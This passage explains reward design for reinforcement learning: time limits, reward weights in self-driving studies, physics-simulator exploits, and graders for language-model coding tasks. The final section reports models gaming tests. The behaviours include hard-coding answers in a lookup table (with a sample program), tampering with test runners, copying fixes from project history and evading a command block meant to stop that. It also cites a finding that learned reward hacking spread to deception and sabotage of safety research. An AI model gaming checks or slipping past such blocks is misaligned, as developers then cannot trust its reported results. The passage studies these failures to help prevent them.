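Suppose a robot can walk indefinitely and earns a reward of 1 per step. With γ = 0.99, the true value of walking is 100. If the program stops every episode after 300 steps and the robot can't tell how much time has passed, each step seems to have a 1 in 300 chance of ending all future reward. Its estimate of that value settles at 1/(1 − 0.99 × 299/300), or about 75. At γ = 0.999, the true value is 1,000 and the estimate is only about 231. The error is worst for places that the robot reaches only late in an episode, because the cutoff comes soon after most visits to them. The robot may therefore learn to avoid the far end of a track even though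 it is safe.

The fix is to use the second line at the time limit. Pardo and colleagues call this partial-episode bootstrapping, where bootstrapping means using one estimate to correct another. An agent trained this way on Hopper, in episodes of only 200 steps, learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

This repair is wrong if the time limit is part of the task, as in a timed competition. The agent should then observe the remaining time, because the best action depends on it. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can wait for a reward of 0 or jump once for a reward of 1, after which it loses 1 at every later step. The best policy is to jump at the last moment, and an agent that can't observe the remaining time can't learn it.

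In a small grid world from the same paper, the choice changed what the agent learned. Goals with rewards of 50 and 20 sit in opposite corners, each move carries a penalty of 1, standing still has no penalty, and the program stops each episode after three steps. An agent trained in the usual way always headed for the nearest goal, even when it couldn't get there in time. An agent that observed the remaining time learned to stay still when no goal was within reach. An agent trained with the corrected target headed for the goal with the reward of 50 from every position, which is right if the time limit exists only during training.

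With either repair, the designer still has to decide which task is intended. In Hopper with a limit of 300 steps, the agent that observed the time learned to throw itself forward just before the end. This works well for covering distance in 300 steps, but a robot that is supposed to keep going would fall over.

The length of the time limit affects learning even if the algorithm handles the limit correctly. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies tasks in which the agent has to reach a goal as quickly as possible. The time limit strongly affected how often an untrained agent reached the goal within 20,000 steps, and agents that reached it more often learned better. The paper recommends tuning the limit as part of the learning method. That is reasonable if the limit is used only for training, but if it is part of the task, changing it also changes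 which policy is best.

### Weights as exchange rates

When a reward function adds up several terms, their weights determine how much of one thing the agent should give up for another. With a reward of +1 per metre and −100 per collision, a car that collides once every 100 metres gets the same total reward as a parked car, which is zero. A car that collides less often than that gets more reward than a parked one.

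The reward for becoming safer still shrinks quickly. A car with one collision per kilometre earns 900 per kilometre, and one with half as many collisions earns 950. If driving time is fixed, the first car can make up the difference by driving about 6% faster, as long as it doesn't collide more often per kilometre.

Knox and colleagues did this kind of arithmetic for published research on self-driving cars. They examined 19 publications, including every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine learning venues, and analysed ten in detail. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the return when the car arrives, when it crashes halfway and when it stays parked. They ignored discounting and often had to assume a route length or a speed.

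In seven of the nine, crashing halfway earned more than staying parked. The table gives the estimates for five of the reward functions.

| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving in the CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

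(The review's appendix prints −515.71 for the crash in the last row, but this doesn't match the reward formula or the final result. The value here follows from the formula.)

In the CARLA case, each metre of progress adds 1 to the reward, and a collision with total damage (1 on the 0-to-1 scale that Knox and colleagues report) subtracts 0.00002. The collision penalty is therefore negligible, and the car loses only the reward it would have earned on the rest of the trip.

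The intersection and the crowd are the two cases in which staying parked is better than crashing. For these, Knox and colleagues calculated how many crashes the weights would tolerate. Let p be the share of successful trips at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p·G(arrive) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

For the intersection, p is (−1 + 10.1)/(0.8 + 10.1), or about 0.835, which is about five successful trips for each crash. A successful trip is about 20 metres long and a crash happens halfway, so the break-even point is one collision per 0.11 km. For the crowd, it is one per 1.02 km. At any lower collision rate, these reward functions give driving a higher return than staying parked.

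Knox and colleagues compared these distances with police-reported collisions in the United States. They started from the rate for drivers aged 16 and 17, the age group with the most collisions per kilometre, and multiplied it by 37 to estimate the rate for drunk drivers of that age. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than this. Even the strictest, for driving through a crowd, would favour driving at about 2,000 times the drunk teenagers' collision rate. By this estimate, the drunk teenagers drive roughly 2,000 km per collision, so a reward of +1 per metre would need a collision penalty of about 2 million to match them.

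The comparison is rough because police reports leave out many minor collisions, which makes human drivers look safer than they are, and because one of the nine tasks is a racing video game. Unreported minor collisions can hardly explain a factor of 2,000, though. The result also describes the reward functions, and a trained agent may drive more safely than its reward function requires, for example because a crash ends a trip that would have earned more reward. The publications date from 2017 to 2020 and describe research prototypes, so the numbers provide little evidence about the cars that companies now operate.

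The comparison of trips is one of eight sanity checks in the review. Four identify definite faults: shaping with no guarantee of safety, a ranking of trips that people would reject, a tolerance for risk that people would reject, and loopholes that an agent can learn. The other four are warnings about missing terms, terms that count the same thing twice, weights tuned by trial and error, and incomplete descriptions of the task. Only one of the ten publications fully described its reward function, discount factor, ending conditions and step length, all of which a reader needs to repeat the arithmetic.

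The time limit also affects how often a car can crash before staying parked would score higher. In the crowd task, a parked car loses 0.1 at each of ten steps per second, and Knox and colleagues assume it stays parked for 120 seconds. If the limit were 240 seconds, it would lose 240 instead of 120. The break-even point would fall from 1.02 to about 0.42 km per collision, so a car could crash more than twice as often per kilometre and still score as well as a parked one.

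### Step length, scale and clipping

Many reward functions reward speed at every step but penalise a collision only once. In the roundabout task, a car driving at 5 metres per second receives 4.9 every tenth of a second, and a collision subtracts 10. The penalty therefore cancels the reward from only about a fifth of a second of driving. If a programmer halved the step length and changed nothing else, the car would receive twice as much reward per second, and the penalty would cancel half as much driving time.

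*Memory-Efficient Parallel Policy Learning for Collapse-Reactive Retreat via Hybrid Terrain Modeling* (2026) avoids this in a reward function for a robot with legs and wheels. The weighted sum of all terms is multiplied by the step length, 0.02 seconds, so the posture terms add reward at a rate per second rather than per step. The fall term has a weight of −4 and a value of one divided by the step length, so a fall reduces the reward by 4 at any step length.

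In the same reward function, the weights alone don't show which term can add most to the return. The term for keeping the centre of mass towards the back has a weight of 4.0, and the term for the correct body pitch has a weight of 2.5. But the code limits the centre-of-mass value to 0.3, while the pitch value can reach 1. Apart from a factor that both terms share, the first can earn at most 1.2 per second and the second 2.5. To compare terms, a designer has to multiply each weight by the range of its term.

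Some learning algorithms change the relative sizes of rewards and penalties without the designer's involvement. The one that Saunders and colleagues used for Space Invaders turns every reward into +1 or −1, so they could not give catastrophes a penalty larger than the rest of the return. The same algorithm would turn a reward of +1 per metre and −100 per collision into +1 and −1, and an agent would then break even at one collision per metre.

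### Choosing the weights

A designer can set a penalty by working backwards from an acceptable failure rate, as in the calculation that led to a collision penalty of 2 million. But an agent that is just starting to learn crashes constantly. If it collides every 50 metres, the penalty averages 40,000 per metre, and the agent will quickly learn to stay parked. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this problem but don't accept it as a reason for a low penalty in the final reward function. They suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small collision weight and raising it to its true value as the agent improves.

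They also propose expressing every term in money. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020 when it weighed small reductions in the risk of death against their cost. If a kilometre of driving were worth $1 to everyone involved, the break-even point would be one death per 11.6 million km. An exchange rate is still needed, but it is now based on a figure that people outside the project can check and dispute.

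Some requirements are awkward to express as a weight. Duburcq and colleagues wanted the exoskeleton to follow a planned motion when nobody was pushing it. They found that rewarding this did not work, because the agent still got more total reward by staying ready for the next push. It gave up some reward now to reduce the risk of a fall that would end the episode. They therefore added a rule that allows large deviations after a push but ends the episode if the robot does not correct them quickly.

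Adjusting a weight also can't help if the term measures the wrong thing. Knox and colleagues consider a reward for the share of the route that a car has covered. Whatever the weight on this term, a taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway would receive the same average reward as one that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before they start, because both cover half the route on average. Most passengers would surely choose the second service. A separate reward for arriving would distinguish the two.

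## Errors in the physics simulator

The designer of a running robot may want to reward forward speed, but during training a simulator, a program that approximates physics, usually calculates that speed. If some movement makes the simulated robot go faster than a real one could, training reinforces that movement as readily as a better stride. Rereading the reward code won't reveal the fault, which is in the positions and speeds that the code receives from the simulator.

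### One step of a simulation

A simulator typically advances in steps of a few milliseconds. The *Numerical Methods Primer* in the documentation for DART, an open-source robotics simulator, describes one step. The program computes every body's acceleration from the forces on it and updates the velocities. It then corrects the velocities so that touching bodies don't move into each other, and updates the positions.

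Accelerations in a simulator depend on how the designer models motors, friction and drag. A simulated motor may deliver its full force instantly, or the program may push a body forward when it has nothing to push against.

Contacts are harder to simulate. Many simulators check for overlapping bodies only once per step. A marble 1 cm across that flies at 20 metres per second moves 4 cm in a 2-millisecond step, so it can pass through a wall 2 cm thick without overlapping it at any check. When bodies do overlap, the simulator has to push them apart, and the result depends on how fast it does so. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares two physics engines common in robotics research. MuJoCo removes an overlap gradually over several steps, while PhysX removes it within one step unless the user limits the speed.

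If a robot's foot sinks 2 cm into the floor, the simulator has to push it out at 5 metres per second to remove the overlap in one 4-millisecond step. A body leaving the floor at that speed would rise 1.3 metres. Spreading the correction over 40 milliseconds reduces the speed to 0.5 metres per second, enough for a rise of only 1.3 cm.

The last source of error is numerical integration, the calculation that turns accelerations into velocities and velocities into positions. Simple methods treat acceleration and velocity as constant during each time step, although both change continuously. This causes a small error in every step, and the choice of method determines whether the errors accumulate.

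### A spring that gains energy

A spring shows how such errors can accumulate. Let x be the displacement of a weight on the spring and v its velocity. The acceleration is −ω²x, where ω (omega) is larger for a spring that oscillates faster. The simplest method, explicit Euler integration, calculates the new displacement x′ and the new velocity v′ from the old values:

x′ = x + vΔt

v′ = v − ω²xΔt

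Here Δt is the length of the step. The energy of the spring is proportional to v² + ω²x². Inserting the new values gives two terms of 2ω²xvΔt with opposite signs, which cancel, and leaves

v′² + ω²x′² = (1 + ω²Δt²)(v² + ω²x²)

Each step therefore multiplies the energy by 1 + ω²Δt². With ω = 50 per second (about eight oscillations per second) and Δt = 0.002 seconds, the energy grows by 1% per step. After 500 steps, or one simulated second, the energy is about 145 times as large, and the spring's top speed is 12 times as high. A real spring's energy would stay the same, or fall because of friction.

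If a simulated robot has springy joints, a reward for speed also rewards movements that produce extra energy through the simulator's error. The gain depends heavily on how fast the joint oscillates. At ω = 10 per second, the energy grows by only 22% in a second, which ordinary friction could easily hide. A designer who tests the simulator with a slow walk may therefore miss the error, even though an agent can exploit it by twitching rapidly.

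Two other methods use almost the same formulas. Semi-implicit Euler integration updates the velocity first, then uses the new velocity to update the position. This keeps v² + ω²x² − ω²Δt·xv exactly constant, so the energy fluctuates within narrow limits instead of growing. Implicit Euler integration calculates the changes from the values at the end of the step, which divides the energy by 1 + ω²Δt² at every step. The table shows the energy after one second for a spring with ω = 50 per second and a starting energy of 1.

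| Method | Step | Energy after one second |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit Euler | 2 ms | 145 |
| Explicit Euler | 1 ms | 12 |
| Explicit Euler | 0.1 ms | 1.28 |
| Semi-implicit Euler | 2 ms | between 0.9 and 1.1 |
| Implicit Euler | 2 ms | 0.007 |

Modern simulators generally avoid explicit Euler. DART and featherstone, a small open-source library, both use the semi-implicit method by default, and featherstone's documentation recommends explicit Euler only for comparison and debugging. MuJoCo's release notes, in a copy on PyUp, recommend an implicit method for all new models. An agent is therefore unlikely to encounter this error today unless the designer has written a simulator from scratch.

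The better methods also have weaknesses. The implicit method loses energy that a real spring would keep, so a robot may learn a gait that works only with the extra damping. The semi-implicit method becomes unstable when ωΔt exceeds 2, so with a 2-millisecond step, ω must not exceed 1,000 per second. A 1 kg mass resting on a contact with a stiffness of a million newtons per metre is at this limit. ArtiSynth's *Mechanical Models II*, part of the manual for a biomechanics simulator, lists both the explicit and semi-implicit methods as unstable for stiff systems.

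### Evolved creatures and a sliding walker

In 1994, the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims published work on virtual creatures made of connected blocks. An evolutionary search varied their bodies and control systems and selected them for swimming, walking or jumping. According to Lehman and colleagues, the simulator at first used a simple Euler method, which was accurate enough for typical motion. Some swimmers then evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, which moved them through the water at unrealistic speeds. This is consistent with the spring formula, in which the fastest oscillations gain the most energy.

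Creatures selected for jumping exploited a different error. When they knocked the corners of two body parts together in a certain way, a bug in the collision code threw them into the air. After Sims fixed both problems, the creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the simulated laws of physics.

Some strange results in these experiments did not come from bad physics. For example, creatures selected for speed on land sometimes evolved to be tall and rigid, and gained speed by falling over. A real tower would do the same, so a better simulator would not have helped. Sims instead let each creature settle before measuring its speed.

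Later researchers evolved soft robots in a simulator that used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, on the assumption that they were more stable. The robots shrank to a few cells, and the longer time steps let their lowest cells sink into the ground before the simulator detected the contact. The simulator then pushed the cells out, and the repeated pushes made the robots vibrate quickly across the floor. The researchers increased the damping at ground contacts, raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator calculated the time step. The search could affect the simulator's accuracy by changing the robots' size, which a designer who tests only a few fixed bodies would probably miss.

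Lehman and colleagues also describe errors unrelated to contacts. In 1997, a search for ways to brake landing aircraft found controllers that produced enormous forces. The forces were too large for the computer's number format and overflowed to zero, so the program recorded no stress on the aircraft and gave a perfect score. In another project, physicists' search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their energy model, but the next search violated another physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

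Krakovna and colleagues include a walking robot from *AI Learns to Walk*, a 2019 video by the YouTube channel Code Bullet. Instead of walking, the robot hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The researchers attribute this to a simulator bug but don't identify the bug. A real robot can also shuffle along the floor on its side, so the sliding alone doesn't establish that there was a bug. Confirming one would require checking whether the motors and the friction with the ground could account for the movement.

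### Hide-and-seek

The best-known series of simulator exploits comes from a game of hide-and-seek. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained one to three hiders against one to three seekers in MuJoCo. Agents could grab movable boxes and ramps and lock them in place. At each step, the hiders received 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. An episode had 240 steps, but the first 96 were a head start for the hiders and earned no reward, so the hiders' return could range from −144 to 144, not counting penalties.

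The endless run mentioned earlier came first, in versions without a boundary. Dharna and colleagues say that the hiders carried a wall as they ran, while Baker and colleagues mention boxes. These may be the same objects, since each game in the final version had at least three elongated boxes. Dharna and colleagues also write that the hiders always won this way, but according to the technology site Packt Hub's summary of OpenAI's blog post, this happened rarely.

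The simulator calculated the run correctly, but on a plane with no boundary. Grabbing an object binds it to the agent, so a hider could keep the box between itself and the seekers as it moved. With a head start of 96 steps and unlimited space, hiders did not need a shelter. In later experiments with no walls, one hider and one seeker, agents developed only two of the six stages of strategy that appeared in the full game. In some of these experiments, the hiders ran away behind boxes.

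The researchers added walls around the playing area and a penalty of 10 for any agent that went too far outside an 18-metre square. The penalty presumably applied at every step outside, because a single deduction of 10 would hardly matter next to the 288 points an agent gains by staying hidden for all 144 steps instead of staying in view.

The agents now used the objects more as the researchers had hoped. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders built shelters from boxes and locked them. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in. Ten million episodes later, the hiders responded by dragging the ramps to the edge of the area and locking them there. The researchers expected this to be the last stage.

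After 380 million episodes in total, however, the seekers learned to "surf". A seeker brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box and rode it to the shelter. This worked because the move action applied a force to the agent even when its feet were off the ground, and grabbing the box tied it to the agent, so the force moved both. A person standing on a box can't travel this way, because their feet push the box backwards as hard as their hands pull it forwards, but the simulator applied no such opposing force.

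The force rule, not a numerical error, caused box surfing, so a shorter time step would not have prevented it. A designer could allow the force only when the agent touches the ground, or apply an equal and opposite force to whatever it stands on. Baker and colleagues count surfing as one of the six stages of strategy, but also list it among the exploits they would like to prevent. The hiders eventually learned to lock every box before building a shelter, although teams of one or two often ran out of time.

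OpenAI's blog post reports that the hiders also learned to remove ramps from the playing area by abusing the contact physics. Dharna and colleagues, who quote the post, add that the hiders pushed a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, and it went through the wall. Neither account explains how the contact calculation let it through, but gradual removal of overlaps probably played a part. If an agent keeps pushing, the ramp can sink into the wall faster than the contact force moves it back, and once it is far enough in, the shortest way out may be on the other side. Packt Hub reports that the seekers used ramps differently, running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle to launch themselves upwards.

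These two exploits, unlike the endless run and the surfing, relied on how the engine handled contact. Stiffer contacts, thicker walls or a limit on how hard agents can push might have prevented them. The hide-and-seek agents, like the StarCraft agents that left the controlled area, increased a reward that was a reasonably good measure of winning.

### Contact errors in current benchmarks

Contact errors still affect widely used robot benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues tested robot policies on tasks such as putting a can into a basket. In one episode, the robot released the can inside the basket. Within a single step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although the robot wasn't touching it. The can flew out, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

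These events were traced to the code that PhysX uses to measure the distance between two shapes. The code treats very small triangles as having no area, and parts of a thin basket wall fell below its size threshold. The engine then calculated an overlap of about 2 cm between objects that were typically 1.5 cm apart, and removed the false overlap in one step. On five tasks with thin-walled containers, 40 of one policy's 44 failures included such an event.

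These policies had not learned to exploit the error, which usually made them fail. But 19 successful episodes also contained the error, most of them in the can task, where a can may fly up and land back in the basket. When the researchers replayed the 19 episodes with a limit on how fast the engine could separate the objects, 10 failed, so some of the successes may have depended on the error. An agent trained on the same success check would receive the same reward for a lucky bounce as for a careful placement.

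### Why a real robot exposes the exploits

A real robot can't use energy that exists only because of an integration error. If it twitches its legs as the simulated swimmers did, it will heat its motors and barely move.

Inaccuracies in a simulator make robots perform worse in reality, and training makes this worse because it selects the behaviour with the highest simulated reward. Suppose a simulator overestimates the speed of one gait in a thousand by 10 metres per second and gets the rest right. Its average error is 0.01 metres per second. But if an agent rewarded for speed explores enough to find the overestimated gait, it will prefer that gait to any other that is less than 10 metres per second faster in reality. The error in the chosen gait can therefore be a thousand times the average error.

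*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes neural networks that had learned to imitate the movements of a four-legged robot. The networks predicted unseen recordings accurately, but none of the 10,000 recorded rows contained a fall, so they had no falls to learn from. Policies trained in the networks fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes simulated by them. In a physics simulation, the same policies fell in all 80 episodes. They had also moved into situations 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as those reached by a policy from the original developers.

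Dharna and colleagues describe an earlier case in which an agent trained in a neural network's imitation of the video game Doom. The agent learned to move so that monsters never fired, or so that their fireballs disappeared as they formed, which the real game doesn't allow.

A policy can fail on a real robot without having exploited the simulator. *PGDG* (2026) trained a two-armed robot to handle boxes and tested it 40 times on each real task. Objects slipped unexpectedly, mainly because the simulator treated a cardboard box as rigid, while the real one deformed and had less grip. The robot had learned a sensible method that needed more friction than the real box provided. The designer has to watch what the robot does to distinguish such a case from an exploit. For example, a good gait looks like walking in the simulator even if it transfers badly, so a gait that twitches there suggests an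 exploit.

Testing on a real robot also comes late and can break the machine, so designers try to find or prevent simulator exploits earlier.

### Smaller steps and speed limits

The simplest remedy is a shorter time step. According to DART, this generally improves stability and contact handling but slows the simulation. For the spring with explicit Euler, halving the step reduces the growth from 145-fold to 12-fold but doubles the computation, while semi-implicit Euler solves the problem with almost no extra computation. Changing the integration method is therefore often the better choice.

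More computation can make a contact error worse. If the engine calculates a false overlap of 2 cm and removes it in one step, shortening the step from 4 milliseconds to 1 raises the speed needed to separate the objects from 5 to 20 metres per second. Zhou and colleagues placed the can in 300 positions in its basket, without a robot, and let the engine run. They observed a similar effect when they increased the number of solver iterations, the rounds of calculation the engine uses to resolve contacts.

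| Engine and setting | Positions from which the can flew out | Exit speed (m/s) | Distance (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX, benchmark settings | 91% | 8.77 | 155 |
| PhysX, more solver iterations | 90% | 16.78 | 200 |
| PhysX, separation at most 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 | 10 |
| PhysX, separation at most 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 | 3.7 |
| MuJoCo, default | 5% | 0.56 | 2.8 |
| MuJoCo, faster removal of overlaps | 42% | 1.99 | 3.8 |

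Limiting the separation speed worked in this test, but in the full benchmark, a limit of 1 metre per second throughout reduced one policy's success rate at putting objects in a basket from 90% to 50%. Repairing the distance calculation worked better. On the five container tasks, the same policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, compared with 89 before, and none of the new episodes contained a false ejection. Its results on 39 other tasks hardly changed.

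Limits on motor force and joint speed are easier to justify, because real motors have such limits. A limit taken from the motor's data sheet prevents much of the twitching that gains energy, and it doesn't exclude anything the real robot could do. A general limit on the robot's speed is less useful, because the highest reward may still come from exploiting an error to reach that limit.

### Randomised physics and a second simulator

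Designers can also vary friction, masses and motor strength between training episodes so that the agent can't rely on one exact setting. Suppose walking earns a reward of 100 under all conditions, while an exploit earns 300 when it works and nothing otherwise. If the exploit works under a tenth of the conditions, it averages 30, which is less than walking earns. If it works under half of them, it averages 150 and is the better choice. An agent that can sense the current conditions may use the exploit whenever it works and walk otherwise, which averages 120 even if the exploit works under only a tenth of the conditions.

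Randomisation therefore works best against exploits that need precise conditions the agent can't detect. Box surfing would probably still work, because the force rule is the same for any friction or mass. Varying the step length would not remove the energy gain from explicit Euler integration either, since the energy grows at every step length.

Training under varied conditions can still help with ordinary inaccuracies. In *PGDG*, policies trained on data with physically simulated variations did better on all four real tasks than policies whose training data varied only in the positions of objects. The improvement came from learning to recover after a slip, although the simulator's friction was still wrong.

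Testing the finished policy in a second simulator is cheaper than testing it on a real robot. The can flew out of the basket from 91% of positions in PhysX but only 5% in MuJoCo, so a policy that depended on this error would lose most of its advantage in MuJoCo. The results depend on the settings as well as the engine. When MuJoCo was set to remove overlaps faster, its figure rose to 42%. A third engine, Bullet, separated a 2 cm overlap at about 1 metre per second by default, but at 10 metres per second with a stronger correction.

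A second simulator can't reveal an error it shares with the first. If the designer copies the hide-and-seek force rule into another engine, the agents can surf there too, and two engines that treat cardboard as rigid will both overestimate its grip. Small differences in friction or timing may also make a sound policy fail in the second simulator.

The designer can also check the simulator's records for impossible movements. The energy of a robot on flat ground should not rise by more than the work its motors have done. Zhou and colleagues use a simpler test that flags an object if it speeds up on contact by more than gravity or the robot could cause. In the can task, engineers agreed with 37 of 40 flags, but on two other benchmarks fewer than a third of the flags they checked were real errors, so a person still has to look at the flagged episodes. Such a test would probably have caught the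 jumping creatures, but not the hiders' endless run, in which every movement was physically consistent.

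## Hand-written graders for language models

Companies also train language models on hand-coded rewards, mainly to make them better at programming and mathematics. The model acts by writing text, which may include program code and computer commands, and a program called a grader scores the result. Many graders run unit tests, which call the model's code with set inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. Others check the model's final answer to a mathematics problem against a stored answer. A grader is a success check, so it can pass when the task is not done, as the robot arm's check did when the block was a metre from the shelf.

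### From an answer to a reward

In a typical round of training, the model makes several attempts at the same task. An attempt may be a single answer, or the model may work as an agent that opens files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. The grader usually gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes an experiment with eight attempts per task. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) The training program scores each attempt relative to its group:

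advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

It then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If one attempt in eight passes, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the passing attempt has an advantage of 2.65 and each failing attempt has an advantage of −0.38. If all eight attempts have the same reward, every advantage is zero, as in the groups of failed bug fixes described earlier.

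A correct attempt and an incorrect attempt that passes the grader get the same advantage, because the formula uses only the reward. In the experiment, the model has to replace each of six digits with a two-digit code from a table, but the grader checks only the last code. Suppose the model gets each code right with probability 0.8, independently of the others. Then 80% of its answers pass, but only 26% have all six codes right, so about two-thirds of the passing answers contain a mistake.

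For bug-fixing tasks, developers can use tests from real software projects. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes collecting changes that a project's maintainers had accepted and separating each one into the fix and its tests. The tests must fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code. This confirms that they distinguish one known bug from one known fix, but they may still not match the task description the model receives. The team found tests of functions unrelated to the description, and tests that required the output to contain a typo. A model that solves such a task as described gets no reward.

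The same team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes tests written by language models. The team kept the candidate tests that agreed best with independently generated solutions. This filter presumably removes many bad tests, but if most of the solutions share a mistake, it can keep a test that rewards that mistake.

Some graders combine several checks in a formula. For tasks that ask an agent to speed up a software library, *Multi-step SWE* (2026) uses the reward

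r = c · v

where c is 1 if the outputs are correct and v is 1 if the speedup exceeds that of a reference solution. Otherwise each is 0. Multiplying them ensures that fast but wrong code earns nothing. The speedup is the geometric mean over several functions, and a function that has become slower counts as unchanged. Suppose an agent makes two functions four times as fast and slows two others to half their speed. The true geometric mean is 1.41, but the grader calculates 2. An agent could therefore gain by speeding up some functions at the expense of others, although there is no report of an agent doing so.

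### A lookup table that passes every test

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. This is the middle value once the numbers are in order, or the mean of the two middle values if the list has an even length. An invented grader gives a reward of 1 if the function passes three tests:

```
assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2
assert median([5]) == 5
assert median([4, 1, 3, 2]) == 2.5
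```

This program passes all of them:

```
def median(numbers):
    known = {(3, 1, 2): 2, (5,): 5, (4, 1, 3, 2): 2.5}
    return known.get(tuple(numbers), 0)
```

The program looks up the answers to the three lists in the tests and returns 0 for any other list, a practice programmers call special-casing. Another program sorts the numbers but returns the upper of the two middle values when the list has even length. It is right for every list of odd length, but it fails the third test and gets no reward. Giving partial reward for each test passed would not help much, because the lookup table would still get 1 and the nearly correct program would get 0.67.

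The model needs access to the test inputs to write the lookup table. They may appear as examples in the task description, or the model may be able to open the test file. A designer can prevent this by generating 20 random lists after the model has finished and comparing its program's outputs with those of a correct program. The lookup table would then fail almost every time. Random tests are less effective against rare errors. A program that is wrong for 5% of lists has a 36% chance of passing 20 random tests and a 0.6% chance of passing 100.

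### Tampering and copied solutions

Special-casing exploits tests that check too little. An agent working on a real computer can also interfere with the grading, for example by changing the tests, the program that runs them or the file that holds the result. This is reward tampering, as defined earlier. The agent can also find and copy an existing solution.

*One to More, More to One* (2026) treats copying separately from attacks on the grader, because a copied fix may be correct. Such a fix might satisfy someone who only wants the bug fixed, but rewarding it reinforces searching for the answer, which is a problem for a developer who wants the model to learn debugging.

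It can also be hard to tell whether an agent was looking for the answer. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) points out that many commands that can reveal a later version of the code are common in ordinary programming. An engineer might read a project's history to understand a bug, and an agent that does the same might come across the fix.

### Exploits learned in training

Copying is especially easy in bug-fixing tasks taken from public projects, because the correct fix already exists in the project's later history. Many projects publish this history on the website GitHub. Before training Qwen3-Coder-Next, the Qwen Team removed the later history and the links to the online copy. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, the agents got around this in the later stages of training by reconnecting the project to GitHub or downloading its history with other tools.

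The team kept network access on because agents need it to install software and read documentation. It blocked any command that contained both a link to a code repository and the name of a network access tool, and told the agent that the action was prohibited. After reading records of the agents' work, the team concluded that this had effectively eliminated the behaviour, but it did not report a rate.

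*The Verification Horizon* reports figures for another model, Qwen-Turbo. The team had again removed later history and disabled the network for tasks that did not need it. An automated review then checked the model's attempts at the training tasks for suspicious behaviour.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Attempts that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
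| Looking up a fix outside the project | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Changing the program that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |

Attempts in which the model retrieved a solution passed more often than average, while those in which it changed the test program passed much less often. The team concludes that cleaning the environment had reduced the advantage of several known exploits. That may be right, but a model may also be more likely to tamper with the tests when it is stuck on a hard task, which would make the pass rate low even if tampering helped. Comparing attempts at the same task with and without tampering would help separate the two explanations.

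Models have behaved similarly in other work. During early training for *Maco-RL* (2026), models took fixes from the project's history and working code from leftover copies elsewhere on the machine. In *Gaia2* (2026), the grader was partly a language model, and the agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its answers until the grader wrongly passed them. Rereading the grader's code would not have revealed this fault, because it was in the language model's judgement.

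In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published a study of a model that learned exploits during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. They focused mainly on what else the model learned. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that learning the exploits drastically increased deception and the sabotage of safety research. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman 2026) reports more cautiously that such behaviour appeared in some evaluations. The most successful remedy was to tell the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable. This reduced the spread to other behaviour but did not fix the loopholes in the graders.

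### Exploits seen in evaluations

An evaluation tests a finished model without training it further. It can show which loopholes a model uses, but usually not whether the model learned to use them from a faulty reward.

In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) looked for faulty graders in 1,860 command-line tasks from five public benchmarks. They told agents to look for ways to pass without solving the task as intended. After more than 40,000 attempts, 395 tasks had at least one apparent exploit. Further attempts, automated classification and manual spot checks confirmed 331 of these tasks as exploitable, about 18% of the original 1,860. The true share may be higher, because the agents could have missed some exploits.

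For the second round, the researchers chose only tasks on which an exploit had already worked, so the 58% exploit rate (3,632 of 6,289 attempts) applies only to those tasks. The most common exploit, found in 2,243 attempts, was a program that passed the tests but contained no real logic. Even when told to look for exploits, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task properly in 1,027 of its 2,462 attempts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 38 of 2,163.

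Thaman instead measured how often models use shortcuts without being told to. He gave 13 models tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up a program. The tasks could be solved honestly or with shortcuts, and the instructions mentioned neither exploits nor monitoring. He then used fixed rules to search the record of each run for exploits. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers and copied them, which counted as an exploit even though the answers were correct.

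The rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero, had a rate of 0.6%. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero further with reinforcement learning, whereas V3's later training relied mainly on worked examples. This suggests that reinforcement learning encourages exploits, but the two models differ in their entire later training, and Thaman does not claim to have isolated the cause. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also had higher rates when their training emphasised reinforcement learning more.

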